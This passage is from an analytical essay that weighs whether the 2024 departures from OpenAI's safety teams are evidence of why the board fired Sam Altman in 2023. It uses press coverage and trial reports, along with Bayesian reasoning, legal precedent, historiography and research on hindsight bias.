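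| One of Kahn's sources | May 2024 | From the team's beginning | The problems were there before the firing |
| All of Kahn's sources | May 2024 | The team's whole existence | Never close to 20% |
| Five of Kahn's sources | May 2024 | After the firing | Access got worse |
| Leike's thread | May 2024 | "Past few months" | The team sometimes struggled for compute |
| Team member relayed by OODA Loop | May 2024 | Not stated | OpenAI often denied requests |
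| The New Yorker, as relayed by Tech Brew | April 2026 | Not stated | About 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware |

Every complaint in the table dates from May 2024 or later. The only account from before the vote is Leike's, and it is optimistic. He gave it on a podcast while he was recruiting, so he was unlikely to criticize his employer, but he also had little to complain about yet because the team was only weeks old.

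Only one anonymous person said outright that the shortage began before the firing. Kahn presents this source as disputing what the other five said, but the two accounts differ less than that suggests. The five said that access to compute "worsened" after the firing, which implies that it was already less than perfect. They also agreed that the team never came near 20%, which would include the four months before the vote. So the team was probably receiving much less than 20% of the compute by November 2023.

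The team was probably below its promised share of compute in November 2023, but whether this was already a serious grievance is close to a guess. It may not have been, because OpenAI had four years to deliver the compute and only four months had passed. Leike had also told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to spend the compute wisely, and had told Wiblin that none of its current methods was really ready to run at scale. A team in that position can get by on a small allocation for a while. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute, and he was still there to do so until the vote.

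The evidence that the compute shortage worsened after the firing is stronger. Five people reported it, their account fits Leike's "past few months", and Sutskever's loss of influence is a simple explanation. Altman or his allies may also have been punishing the team for its leader's vote, or new products may have needed the chips, but Kahn's sources did not make either claim. By their account, the firing failed, Sutskever lost his position, and his team then lost access to compute. This helps explain why Leike left, but it cannot explain why the directors had voted to fire Altman months earlier.

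Even an early shortage could only have influenced directors who knew about it. Sutskever must have known roughly what his own team was getting, so a shortage could have influenced his vote, though none of this reporting quotes him giving that as a reason. The reporting also doesn't show that D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner knew of a shortage. They could have read the promise on OpenAI's website, and either of the team's leaders could have told them that the company was not keeping it. An earlier message from Leike to the board, made public later, is more direct evidence of what the directors had heard. If Altman had assured them that the team was getting its 20%, the shortfall would have been a matter of candour as well as safety, but neither Kahn nor Bloomberg reports that he told them anything about it.

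## How did commentators reread the firing after the departures?

On 15 May 2024, two days before Leike explained why he had resigned, Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, connected the exits with Altman's firing. He recalled a question that had circulated online since November 2023, "What did Ilya see?", which reflected a theory that Sutskever had come across some alarming breakthrough. Over the next two weeks other writers made better arguments, but most of them drew several conclusions at once, and the departures support some of those conclusions better than others.

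These articles tend to conflate four claims. The motive claim is that disagreement over safety was among the directors' reasons for firing Altman. The justification claim is that they were right to fire him, whatever their reasons. The character claim is that Altman has the faults they alleged, above all a habit of misleading people. The aftermath explanation is that people left because the failed firing changed the company and made safety work there more difficult.

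Whether the firing was justified, whether safety motivated it, and whether it ruined the Superalignment team's standing are separate questions. If the directors fired Altman for hiding a side business, they may have been right, even though safety had nothing to do with it. If they fired him over safety, they may have misjudged the danger. The failed firing could have ruined the team's standing even if no director had considered safety, because the team's leader had voted with the losing side.

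### Salib's argument in Lawfare

The most carefully argued of these articles is by a law professor. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, wrote on the legal site Lawfare that it was once "perhaps possible" to see the firing as "pure corporate politics", with directors bristling at a powerful founder. The departures, he thought, made that harder to believe. Most of his argument, though, is about the state of the company in May 2024, and it goes roughly like this:

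1. Leike, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe honestly believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. OpenAI is arguably the best place in the world for people who believe that, since it has the best AI systems to study, talented colleagues and a great deal of money. It is also a good place from which to sound the alarm.
3. They would give this up only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.
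4. They gave it up.
5. So OpenAI has abandoned that commitment.

Salib anticipated two replies. The first was that the Superalignment team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant. But both leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable, since Leike had co-invented the training method that made chatbots useful and Sutskever was one of the most successful AI researchers alive. The second was that OpenAI's leaders had sincerely come to think AI was less dangerous. Salib thought it would still be "wildly irresponsible" to disband the team ten months after treating the danger as existential, especially when the company's own safety experts were unconvinced.

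The third premise is the weak one. Leike went to Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) noted, so he did not have to give up working on AI safety at a leading laboratory. He only had to think another laboratory was a better place for it. O'Keefe gave no reason for leaving, which makes him a poor example. A weaker version of the argument still holds, mostly because Leike said outright that safety was coming second.

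Salib connected the departures to the firing by writing that the board had "cited a lack of trust that Altman would candidly share safety-relevant information". The board did complain about Altman's candour, but it never said what he had been less than candid about. Adding "safety-relevant" makes the directors and the departing employees seem to have the same complaint, so the departures look like confirmation. Salib's only other reason to think they shared the same worries is that the directors who lost their seats were "safety-focused". That is a fair description of Toner and McCauley, but it doesn't establish why they voted as they did.

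Salib also counted "the ousted board members" among the departures that signalled a change inside OpenAI. These directors lost their seats in the settlement that brought Altman back rather than quitting in protest, so their removal fits the aftermath explanation much better than the motive claim. Still, "harder to believe" is a modest phrase, and Salib never argued that the directors had been right to fire Altman.

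### Losing faith in Altman

In *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, published by Vox on 17 May, Sigal Samuel gave a more ordinary answer to "What did Ilya see?" Samuel suggested that those leaving were more pessimistic about Altman than about technology. Besides Sutskever and Leike, at least five safety-conscious employees had quit or been pushed out since November. People familiar with the company told Samuel that such employees had lost faith in Altman, and one described trust collapsing "like dominoes falling one by one".

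*Sutskever and Leike Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2024), a blog post, quoted more of Samuel's reasoning. Altman had been raising money from autocratic governments such as Saudi Arabia's for a company to make AI chips, which alarmed employees who thought that more chips would only speed up the technology. An insider said that staff had gradually stopped believing OpenAI's statements about what it valued. Few of them said any of this in public because of their exit agreements. Samuel concluded that people were leaving the safety teams because they distrusted Altman, rather than because of a secret discovery.

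This argument mainly supports the character claim, and it would do so whatever the directors' motives were. It also lends some support to the board's complaint, which it resembles, because employees and directors had separately come to distrust Altman. But employees can lose faith in a chief executive over chips and broken promises without knowing what he told the board.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* summarized Samuel's report and raised some objections. Most of the staff had backed Altman in November, which hardly suggests widespread distrust. Competitors might have been forcing OpenAI to put speed before safety, or its managers might have come to think that AGI was further off. Either could have made the safety teams lose influence under any chief executive. The Decoder also overstated the findings of the law firm WilmerHale when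 it wrote that the firm's investigation had exonerated Altman and found the firing unjustified. WilmerHale had found that the firing was within the directors' discretion.

Fortune's coverage became more careful within a week. On 17 May, Goldman and Kahn stated as fact, without evidence, that safety had been a point of contention on the board. Six days later, in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, Goldman (2024) argued that the unity of November, when hundreds of employees threatened to quit in support of Altman, now looked like "a distant memory". Since November, OpenAI had faced the row over its exit agreements, the news about the Superalignment team's missing compute, and the actor Scarlett Johansson's accusation that a ChatGPT voice sounded like her. Goldman conceded that Altman's direct part in the departures was "not clear", but found it hard to imagine that the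 tone he set had nothing to do with them.

Goldman's argument about the character of Altman's leadership depends on there being no more plausible explanation for the departures, but she supplied one herself. Since ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had hired hundreds of people, many from product, sales and marketing, to work beside researchers who had joined a noncommercial laboratory. An analyst she interviewed thought some of the company's troubles were common in start-ups growing this fast. A clash between the two groups could have driven safety researchers out even if the board had never fired Altman. For the firing itself, Goldman gave only the board's own reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

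Other writers left out safety. Zeff wrote in *Sam Altman's 'Inconsistent Candor' Is Showing* that the board's phrase had new relevance because "creatives and former employees" were again questioning whether OpenAI could be trusted. An actor's complaint supports this argument about trust just as much as a safety researcher's resignation does.

### Right to fire him, but not over safety

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, has defended the directors more persistently than almost anyone, and he rejects the claim about motive. In *OpenAI #12*, he restated in 2025 a conclusion he had reached soon after the firing. He argued that Altman had lied to one director about what another had said in order to force Toner off the board, had misled and mistreated employees, and had been careless about disclosing his outside financial interests. In his view, the directors had to remove Altman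 because a board cannot do its job if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it.

Zvi called the story that the directors had acted over AI safety a "false narrative", spread largely by Altman's allies. In his view, safety played a part mainly because Altman and his allies feared a takeover by "safety people", which led Altman to try to get rid of Toner. People worried about AI could cite the safety story to the directors' credit, while Altman's supporters could use it to portray the directors as zealots.

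Zvi had made up his mind about whether the firing was justified before anyone left, so he did not base that judgment on the departures. In May 2024 he used them to judge whether OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly. He argued that leaving was a credible signal because it required sacrifice, and that a remarkable share of the company's safety researchers had now left. He allowed that the exits of Sutskever and Leike alone might have been personal fallout from the firing, but the larger pattern worried him. By 2025 he was describing the loss of most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers as a purge that followed Altman's victory, a strong form of the aftermath explanation. He added that the company still had many excellent people working on safety and had behaved more responsibly than several of its rivals.

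One commentator wrote that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what happened. But they could have told the truth and still overreacted, if a reprimand and closer supervision would have been enough. WilmerHale's findings are compatible with this possibility.

The other problem is that some of the falsehoods on Zvi's list concerned safety reviews of new models. Zvi counts these as ordinary misconduct because the offence was lying. Someone else could reasonably describe the vote as partly about safety, since directors who are misinformed about safety reviews cannot oversee safety. Zvi and Salib therefore disagree less than it seems. Zvi denies that the directors fired Altman because they feared AI more than he did, while Salib suggests that they could not trust what he told them about safety.

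| Writer | Motive claim | Justification claim | Character claim | Aftermath explanation | What the departures support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salib | Suggested | Not argued | Implied | Partly, through the directors' removal | OpenAI gave safety less priority by May 2024 |
| Samuel | Not needed | Not needed | Central | Suggested by counting exits from November | Some safety staff distrusted Altman |
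| Goldman and Kahn | Asserted without evidence | Not argued | Not argued | Suggested by the timing | Safety staff were unhappy by May 2024 |
| Goldman | Not argued | Not argued | Suggested, through the "tone" he set | Partly | Discontent among safety and policy staff |
| Zvi | Rejected | Central | Central | Central to his account of later events | Safety work became harder after the firing failed |

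The departures give the least support to the claim that the firing was justified, because whether the directors acted rightly depends on what they knew in November 2023. One commenter under Tsai's post still wrote that it was "becoming more and more clear that the board was right to fire Altman". Another thought it all sounded like "a tech company being a tech company".

At the end of May, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information and in some cases had been "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, wrote that every bit of evidence since the firing had seemed to support his defence of the directors. By then that evidence included a director's first-hand account, which bears on the claims about motive and character in a way no resignation can. It is therefore difficult to tell how much any rereading after Toner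 spoke rested on the departures.

### A power struggle, or the losing side leaving

Many people still saw the firing as a management matter. The journalist Kara Swisher had called the directors "a clod of a board" and, by Marcus's account, thought they had no legitimate reason to question Altman's candour. Bret Taylor, the new board's chairman, answered Toner by repeating WilmerHale's finding that the firing had not been about product safety or the pace of development.

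In May 2024, the evidence favored the view that the firing was largely unrelated to the safety team's treatment. WilmerHale had worked from interviews and documents, while the commentators who brought up safety were mostly reasoning from who had quit. Even if the company had neglected its safety team, the board could have bungled the dismissal for other reasons. But defenders of this view still did not say what the "breakdown in trust" had been about.

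Other commentators accepted that there had been a conflict over safety and thought the departures showed which side had lost. Tsai saw nothing wrong with wanting chips, but concluded that "the safety folks lost the power struggle" at OpenAI. The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the result. In The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), he wrote that May 2024 "will be remembered as the month that the AI safety movement died". He thought the practical work of making AI safer was just beginning. In a passage Semafor summarised, he argued that people had settled very few safety questions before they invented the computer or the printing press.

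If Tsai and Cowen are right, the departures are weak evidence about whether OpenAI had become reckless, because people who lose a power struggle tend to leave whether or not they were right. Their interpretation is closer to the motive claim than Taylor's is, since they assume that safety divided the company. But it leaves open when the two sides formed and whether D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner belonged to one of them.

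### The rereading in court

A jury heard about the departures and the firing in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of betraying the charity he had helped fund. By then Musk ran a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI argued that this was why he had sued.

That accusation did not depend on why four directors had voted to fire Altman. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also tried to keep the wider argument about AI out of her courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Even so, Harrison Dupré (2026) observed in *Under Threat of Perjury* that much of the legal battle centred on the firing.

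Musk's lawyers brought the two subjects together on Thursday 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) described the day's three witnesses:

- Rosie Campbell, the policy researcher who had left in late 2024, testified about the end of the safety teams and her worry that the new directors had less experience of safety than the old ones. This was evidence for the aftermath explanation.
- Tasha McCauley, in a recorded deposition, testified that the directors had doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. This was evidence about character and about the directors' motives.
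- David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified about how nonprofit boards should behave. This bore on the justification claim.

Schizer's testimony was the most hypothetical. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, asked him to assume that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. As an expert witness, he did not decide whether any of it had happened.

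A juror who heard all this in one day could easily have taken it as a single story in which directors worried about safety fired a dishonest chief executive, he came back, and the safety teams disappeared. The Mendocino Voice's account says Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but OpenAI had already dissolved it that May. Whoever made the mistake, it shows how easily people can treat separate departures as one event.

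In his closing argument, Molo argued that the neglect of safety was part of the betrayal of OpenAI's mission, and he used the firing to attack Altman's credibility. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's team had brought up the firing throughout the trial to argue that even OpenAI's own board didn't trust Altman. "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," Molo told the jury. This argument requires only that the directors thought Altman was dishonest, so it would have worked equally well if they had fired him for lying about something unrelated to safety, such as his expenses.

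OpenAI's lawyers did not need to settle the directors' motives either. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that William Savitt, cross-examining Musk, implied that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. Sarah Eddy, closing for the company, told the jurors to judge for themselves who was telling the truth, and said that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central dispute as whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026) without having to decide why the directors had fired Altman.

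## When can a later event be evidence of an earlier motive?

The directors voted to fire Altman in November 2023, so nothing that happened in 2024 can have influenced their votes. But a later event can be evidence of an earlier one, as a scar is evidence of a wound, and some commentators drew conclusions about the directors' reasons from resignations six months after the firing. Motives are harder to infer this way, and lawyers, historians, psychologists and political scientists have all worked on when such inferences are sound.

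### Two ways for a later event to be evidence

In an invented example, the trustees of a hospital dismiss its chief executive and say only that they have lost confidence in her. Six months later, a group of nurses resign, complaining that the wards are understaffed. Did the trustees dismiss her because of staffing?

The resignations cannot have caused the trustees' motive, but they can be evidence of it if the wards were short of staff before the dismissal. The shortage might have worried the trustees and later driven the nurses out. The motive and the resignations would then share a cause, so either one is some reason to expect the other. But if the shortage began after the dismissal, because the next chief executive cut the budget, the resignations are not evidence of why the trustees acted.

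A later event can also bring an older record to light. In July 1973 a former White House aide, Alexander Butterfield, told a Senate committee that President Nixon had a system for recording his conversations. In one recording, made on 23 June 1972 and released in August 1974, Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation of the Watergate break-in. The tape recorded Nixon's intent at the time. Butterfield's testimony, given a year later, is relevant to that intent only because it led to the tape.

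When records come out late, someone has usually chosen which ones to release. An organisation that publishes three emails out of three thousand may have picked the three that help its case. Nobody could suspect Nixon of releasing his tapes to make himself look good, because he fought in court to keep them private.

If one of the nurses had kept an email about staffing that the trustees received a month before the dismissal, that email would be much better evidence than her resignation.

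### How far the odds should move

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

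The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. So evidence that fits a hypothesis perfectly still doesn't support it if that evidence would be just as likely were the hypothesis false. The formula is the same whether E happened before or after the act that H is meant to explain. Timing matters only because it affects how probable E is if H is true and if H is false.

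In the hospital case, let H be the hypothesis that staffing was among the trustees' reasons for the dismissal, and suppose its probability is initially 20%. Suppose the chance that the wards were short of staff before the dismissal is 90% if H is true and 50% if it is false, since many hospitals are short of staff and their trustees don't act on it. We also assume that the chance of the nurses resigning is 80% if there was an early shortage and 20% if there wasn't.

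The resignations are good evidence of an early shortage, with a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%), but much weaker evidence of the trustees' motive. If H is true, the probability of the resignations is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If H is false, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. The likelihood ratio for H is therefore only 1.48, which raises its probability from 20% to 27%.

| What is learned | Probability if staffing was a reason | Probability if it was not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
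|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurses resigned | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 27% |
| The nurses resigned, and the upheaval might have driven them out anyway | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 22% |
| The wards were definitely short of staff before the dismissal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 31% |

The second row allows for the possibility that the dismissal itself led to the resignations. If the dismissal disrupted the hospital so much that nurses had a 60% chance of resigning even without an early shortage, their resignations do little to distinguish between the two hypotheses.

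The third row shows the highest probability that the resignations can support, 31%. In this example, they bear on the motive only by making an early shortage more likely, so they can't raise the probability more than proof of the shortage would. If the old staff rotas already prove the shortage, the resignations add nothing. To go above 31%, an investigator would need evidence connecting the shortage to the trustees, such as the minutes of a meeting at which they discussed it.

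### What courts do with facts that come out later

Employment lawyers often face a version of this problem, because employers tend to learn more about people after dismissing them. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), a newspaper company had dismissed Christine McKennon, a 62-year-old secretary who had worked there for about 30 years. The company said it was cutting costs, and she sued for age discrimination. During the case, she admitted that in her last year she had copied confidential financial documents and taken them home as "insurance" in case the company was about to dismiss her for her age. The company then argued that it would have fired her immediately if it had known. Two lower courts agreed that this defeated her claim completely.

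The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts. "The employer could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have," Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote. McKennon's copying did affect what she could win. As a general rule, Kennedy wrote, courts should not order an employer to rehire someone it would lawfully dismiss again immediately. But the employer must first prove that it would have dismissed the person for that misconduct alone. Even that proof would not show why it actually fired McKennon.

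The case is a limited guide to motives because the court never had to work out which of the facts known to McKennon's employer had motivated it. The company had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had discriminated against her. Kennedy contrasted her case with "mixed-motives" cases, in which an employer has both a lawful and an unlawful reason. The claim about OpenAI also involves mixed motives, since it is only that safety was among the directors' reasons. Excluding what the directors did not know doesn't show which of the facts they did know motivated them.

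In 1888, the English Court of Appeal reached what looks like the opposite result in *Boston Deep Sea Fishing and Ice Co v Ansell*. A company dismissed its managing director and later learned that he had defrauded it. The court let the company use the fraud to justify the dismissal, whether or not it had known about the fraud at the time. The director also lost his claim to salary for the part of the year he had already worked.

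The two decisions are compatible because the courts were deciding different questions. McKennon sued under a statute that forbids dismissing people for a particular reason, so the employer's reason mattered. In Ansell's case, the question was whether the company was entitled to end the contract, and his fraud entitled it to do so even if it had dismissed him for no good reason. Similarly, misconduct by Altman that came to light in 2024 could help show that OpenAI had grounds to remove him, but it could not explain the votes of directors who did not know about it when they voted. Nor would it show that they had acted responsibly, since a board can fire someone for a bad reason and learn only later that there was a good one.

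### Later conduct as proof of earlier intent

American criminal courts regularly use later conduct to prove what somebody intended or knew earlier. Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using a person's other wrongs to show that they acted in keeping with a bad character, but it allows courts to admit those wrongs for other purposes, including "proving motive, opportunity, intent, preparation, plan, knowledge". The rule does not distinguish between wrongs committed before the alleged crime and wrongs committed after it.

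The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Latney* (1997) explains the reasoning. A jury had convicted Latney of helping somebody sell crack cocaine in September 1994, partly because a videotape showed his Lincoln. His lawyer suggested that he might have been a bystander. But eight months after the sale, police had found more than 250 grams of crack in his house and more in the same car. The judges held that this made it more likely that he had known what was happening in September. They accepted that he might have entered the trade after the sale, but said this affected how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether it was relevant.

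The same court gave the example of a murder in 1990. If police arrest the defendant in 1993 with a pistol that leaves the same distinctive markings as those on the fatal bullet, the pistol is obviously relevant, though finding it on him three hours after the shooting would have been stronger evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a smuggling case in which prosecutors used a man's part in a run in December 1988 to show that he had known what was in a truck that crossed the border that September.

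Judges haven't always accepted this. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, wrote in 1978 that the logic of proving earlier intent by later activity "escapes us", though it softened its position ten years later. Its doubt had some basis, because what someone knows now is weaker evidence of what they knew before than of what they will know later. Someone who could make crack in 1995 could almost certainly still make it in 1996, but someone who could make it in 1997 may have learned only that year. People acquire grievances too, so an employee who is bitter about a company in May may have had no complaint the November before.

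The courts also inferred a person's earlier state of mind from that same person's later conduct. Latney's conduct in May 1995, for example, was evidence of his own state of mind in September 1994. Inferring a director's state of mind from a resigning employee's also requires some reason to think that the two knew the same facts or talked to each other. Of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, only Sutskever was also an employee who resigned in 2024.

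Several commentators argued from Altman's character that if he misled employees about their equity in 2024, he had probably misled the directors in 2023. At a trial, Rule 404(b) would forbid that inference. The usual justification for the ban is that jurors make too much of such evidence, not that it is worthless, so readers outside a courtroom may give it some weight. But it is evidence of what Altman did, and only indirectly of why the directors voted as they did.

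### Statements that look backward

The timing of a person's statement about their own reasons strongly affects its value as evidence. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an army doctor's conviction for poisoning his wife. Two days after she fell ill, she had told her nurse, "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me." The defence had suggested suicide, and the prosecution argued in part that the accusation was evidence of her state of mind because it implied that she wanted to live.

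Justice Benjamin Cardozo rejected the argument. Courts accept what people said at the time as evidence of what they felt or intended. In *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed letters in which a man wrote that he meant to travel with a particular companion. Cardozo distinguished such statements of intention from "declarations of memory, pointing backwards to the past". Mrs Shepard's accusation was about the past and, worse, about an act by somebody else. He also doubted that any jury could use it only as evidence of her mood, because the "reverberating clang of those accusatory words would drown all weaker sounds".

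A resignation letter written in May 2024 is good evidence of how its author felt that month. It is weaker evidence of why other people voted as they did the previous November, because it concerns a past act and the act was someone else's, which are the two defects Cardozo identified. A memorable phrase such as "shiny products" may also distract readers from less striking evidence of what Helen Toner was thinking six months earlier.

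Shepard's case concerned hearsay, meaning words spoken out of court by someone the other side cannot question. A director who explains her own reasons under oath is also looking back, but a lawyer can question her about the details. Her testimony deserves much more weight than a colleague's impression, though less than an email she sent on the day of the vote.

### Significance and intention

Historians face the same problem whenever an action turns out to matter in ways that nobody expected. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner (1969) used the term "mythology of prolepsis" for the error of treating an action's later significance as part of what the person meant by it. One of his examples was the poet Petrarch's climb up Mont Ventoux in the fourteenth century, which later writers treated as the start of the Renaissance. Perhaps it was, but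 Petrarch cannot have climbed the mountain in order to start the Renaissance. Similarly, John Locke cannot have meant his theory of signs to anticipate George Berkeley's metaphysics, which Berkeley published only after Locke's death.

Skinner did not object to describing the past in the light of what came later, which historians can hardly avoid. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is a good sentence, although nobody could have known it in 1618. Ahlskog argues that historians must nevertheless understand an action as the person who did it understood it before they can redescribe it in terms of its consequences. Skinner's wider theory of how to read old texts has been criticized, for example in *Quentin Skinner’s Revised Historical Contextualism*, but the warning about prolepsis depends only on the fact that people cannot aim at consequences they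 have no conception of.

Historians of AI may well describe the firing as the moment when the safety researchers lost control of OpenAI. They could be right about the firing's significance even if no director was thinking about safety that day.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Even people who avoid Skinner's error may misjudge how things looked beforehand because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that made the bias famous. Students in Israel read a passage about an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group got only the passage. Four other groups were also told the outcome, but each was told a different one, so three of the four outcomes were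 false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

Students who had not learned an outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who were not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and Fischhoff calculated that hearing an outcome roughly doubled its odds on average. The nurses' resignations would not justify increasing the odds of the hypothesis about the trustees by that much.

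Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant to them. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, anyone who rereads the press coverage of November 2023 knowing that OpenAI's safety team later fell apart is likely to focus on every mention of safety and pass over Altman's chip company.

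In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, 94 students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of others who did not, and their error was almost as large, at 8.7 points.

Knowing what happened can also distort people's memory of what they expected. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible results of Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A former employee who recalls in 2024 that the warning signs were there all along may be sincere but wrong about how clear they were.

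Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues, reports one of the failures, a repeat of the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference, and the effect was only 0.12 when all the data were pooled. The other failure may well be an earlier version of the same study, since the two descriptions are almost identical. The bias has also appeared in many other experiments and in real settings such as medical diagnosis and court cases, so it is probably real, but we shouldn't assume that its size is always 10.8 points.

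These experiments measured how predictable an outcome seemed and did not cover motives. Applying the result to motives is an analogy, though a natural one, because both tasks require people to reconstruct what others had in mind before they knew how things would turn out. Fischhoff also accepted that people can properly learn from outcomes. Someone who has seen four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances a little on hearing of another Gurkha victory. People go wrong when they revise their beliefs by more than the outcome warrants and do not notice.

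In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. For the firing, that means reading what people wrote in 2023 before reading what they said about it later.

### Tests for a single case

Political scientists often have to explain events that happened only once, such as a particular war, so they can't compare hundreds of cases. Instead, they can use process tracing, which means working out the causes of one event from evidence about the steps that led to it. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts such evidence by whether it must exist if the hypothesis is true and whether it would be surprising if the hypothesis were false. The answers give four tests, shown here with invented probabilities and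 examples like Van Evera's.

| Test | Example | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Odds of guilt if evidence found | Odds of guilt if evidence absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The suspect was in the state on the day of the murder | 0.98 | 0.50 | × 2 | × 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | A witness saw the suspect holding the gun just after the shot | 0.20 | 0.01 | × 20 | × 0.8 |
| Straw in the wind | The suspect had quarrelled with the victim | 0.60 | 0.40 | × 1.5 | × 0.7 |
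| Doubly decisive | A camera that filmed the killer's face shows the suspect | 0.95 | 0.05 | × 19 | × 0.05 |

A hypothesis that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing does little to confirm it. Smoking-gun evidence nearly confirms a hypothesis, but not finding any does little to weaken it, because most murderers avoid being seen with the gun. Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely.

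One hoop test for a claim about motive is whether the person knew about the supposed reason before acting. The newspaper company in McKennon's case failed this test. A record from the time in which the person gives that reason would be a smoking gun. Later resignations by other people are usually straws in the wind, because they might not follow even if the hypothesis is true and would not be very surprising if it is false.

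Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, argue in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017) and the book *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022) that researchers should use the likelihood ratio directly. Van Evera's tests then become regions on a continuous scale, and researchers don't have to settle whether a piece of evidence is a weak smoking gun or a strong straw. Fairfield and Charman express the weight of evidence in decibels so that researchers can add up separate pieces. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 10 counts as 10 decibels, and evidence that doubles them counts as about 3. The nurses' resignations would count as 1.7.

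Two of their recommendations matter a good deal for inferring motives. The first is to compare a hypothesis with a specific rival instead of with its negation. It is hard to say how likely the nurses' resignations were if staffing was not a reason for the dismissal. It is easier to say how likely they were if the trustees had discovered a false expenses claim and the upheaval then drove people away. The second is to compare hypotheses that cannot both be true, but the safety and candour explanations of Altman's firing could both be true.

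The other recommendation is to judge each new piece of evidence in light of the evidence already counted. Suppose a second group of nurses resigns, and then a third. Multiplying three factors of 1.48, one for each group, gives 3.2, but the ceiling in that example was 1.8, because all the resignations are evidence about the motive only through the same shortage. If the later groups left mainly because their friends had gone, their resignations add even less.

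One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the probabilities. Two careful people could give the nurses' resignations ratios of 1.1 and 3, and the apparent precision would only hide their disagreement. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that the numbers are matters of judgment. But people who write them down have to say how likely the evidence would be if their view were wrong, which commentators who argue from later events very often leave out.

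### Conditions for a valid inference

A later event is useful evidence of an earlier motive to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. The supposed reason existed before the act, and the person who acted knew of it or believed in it at the time.
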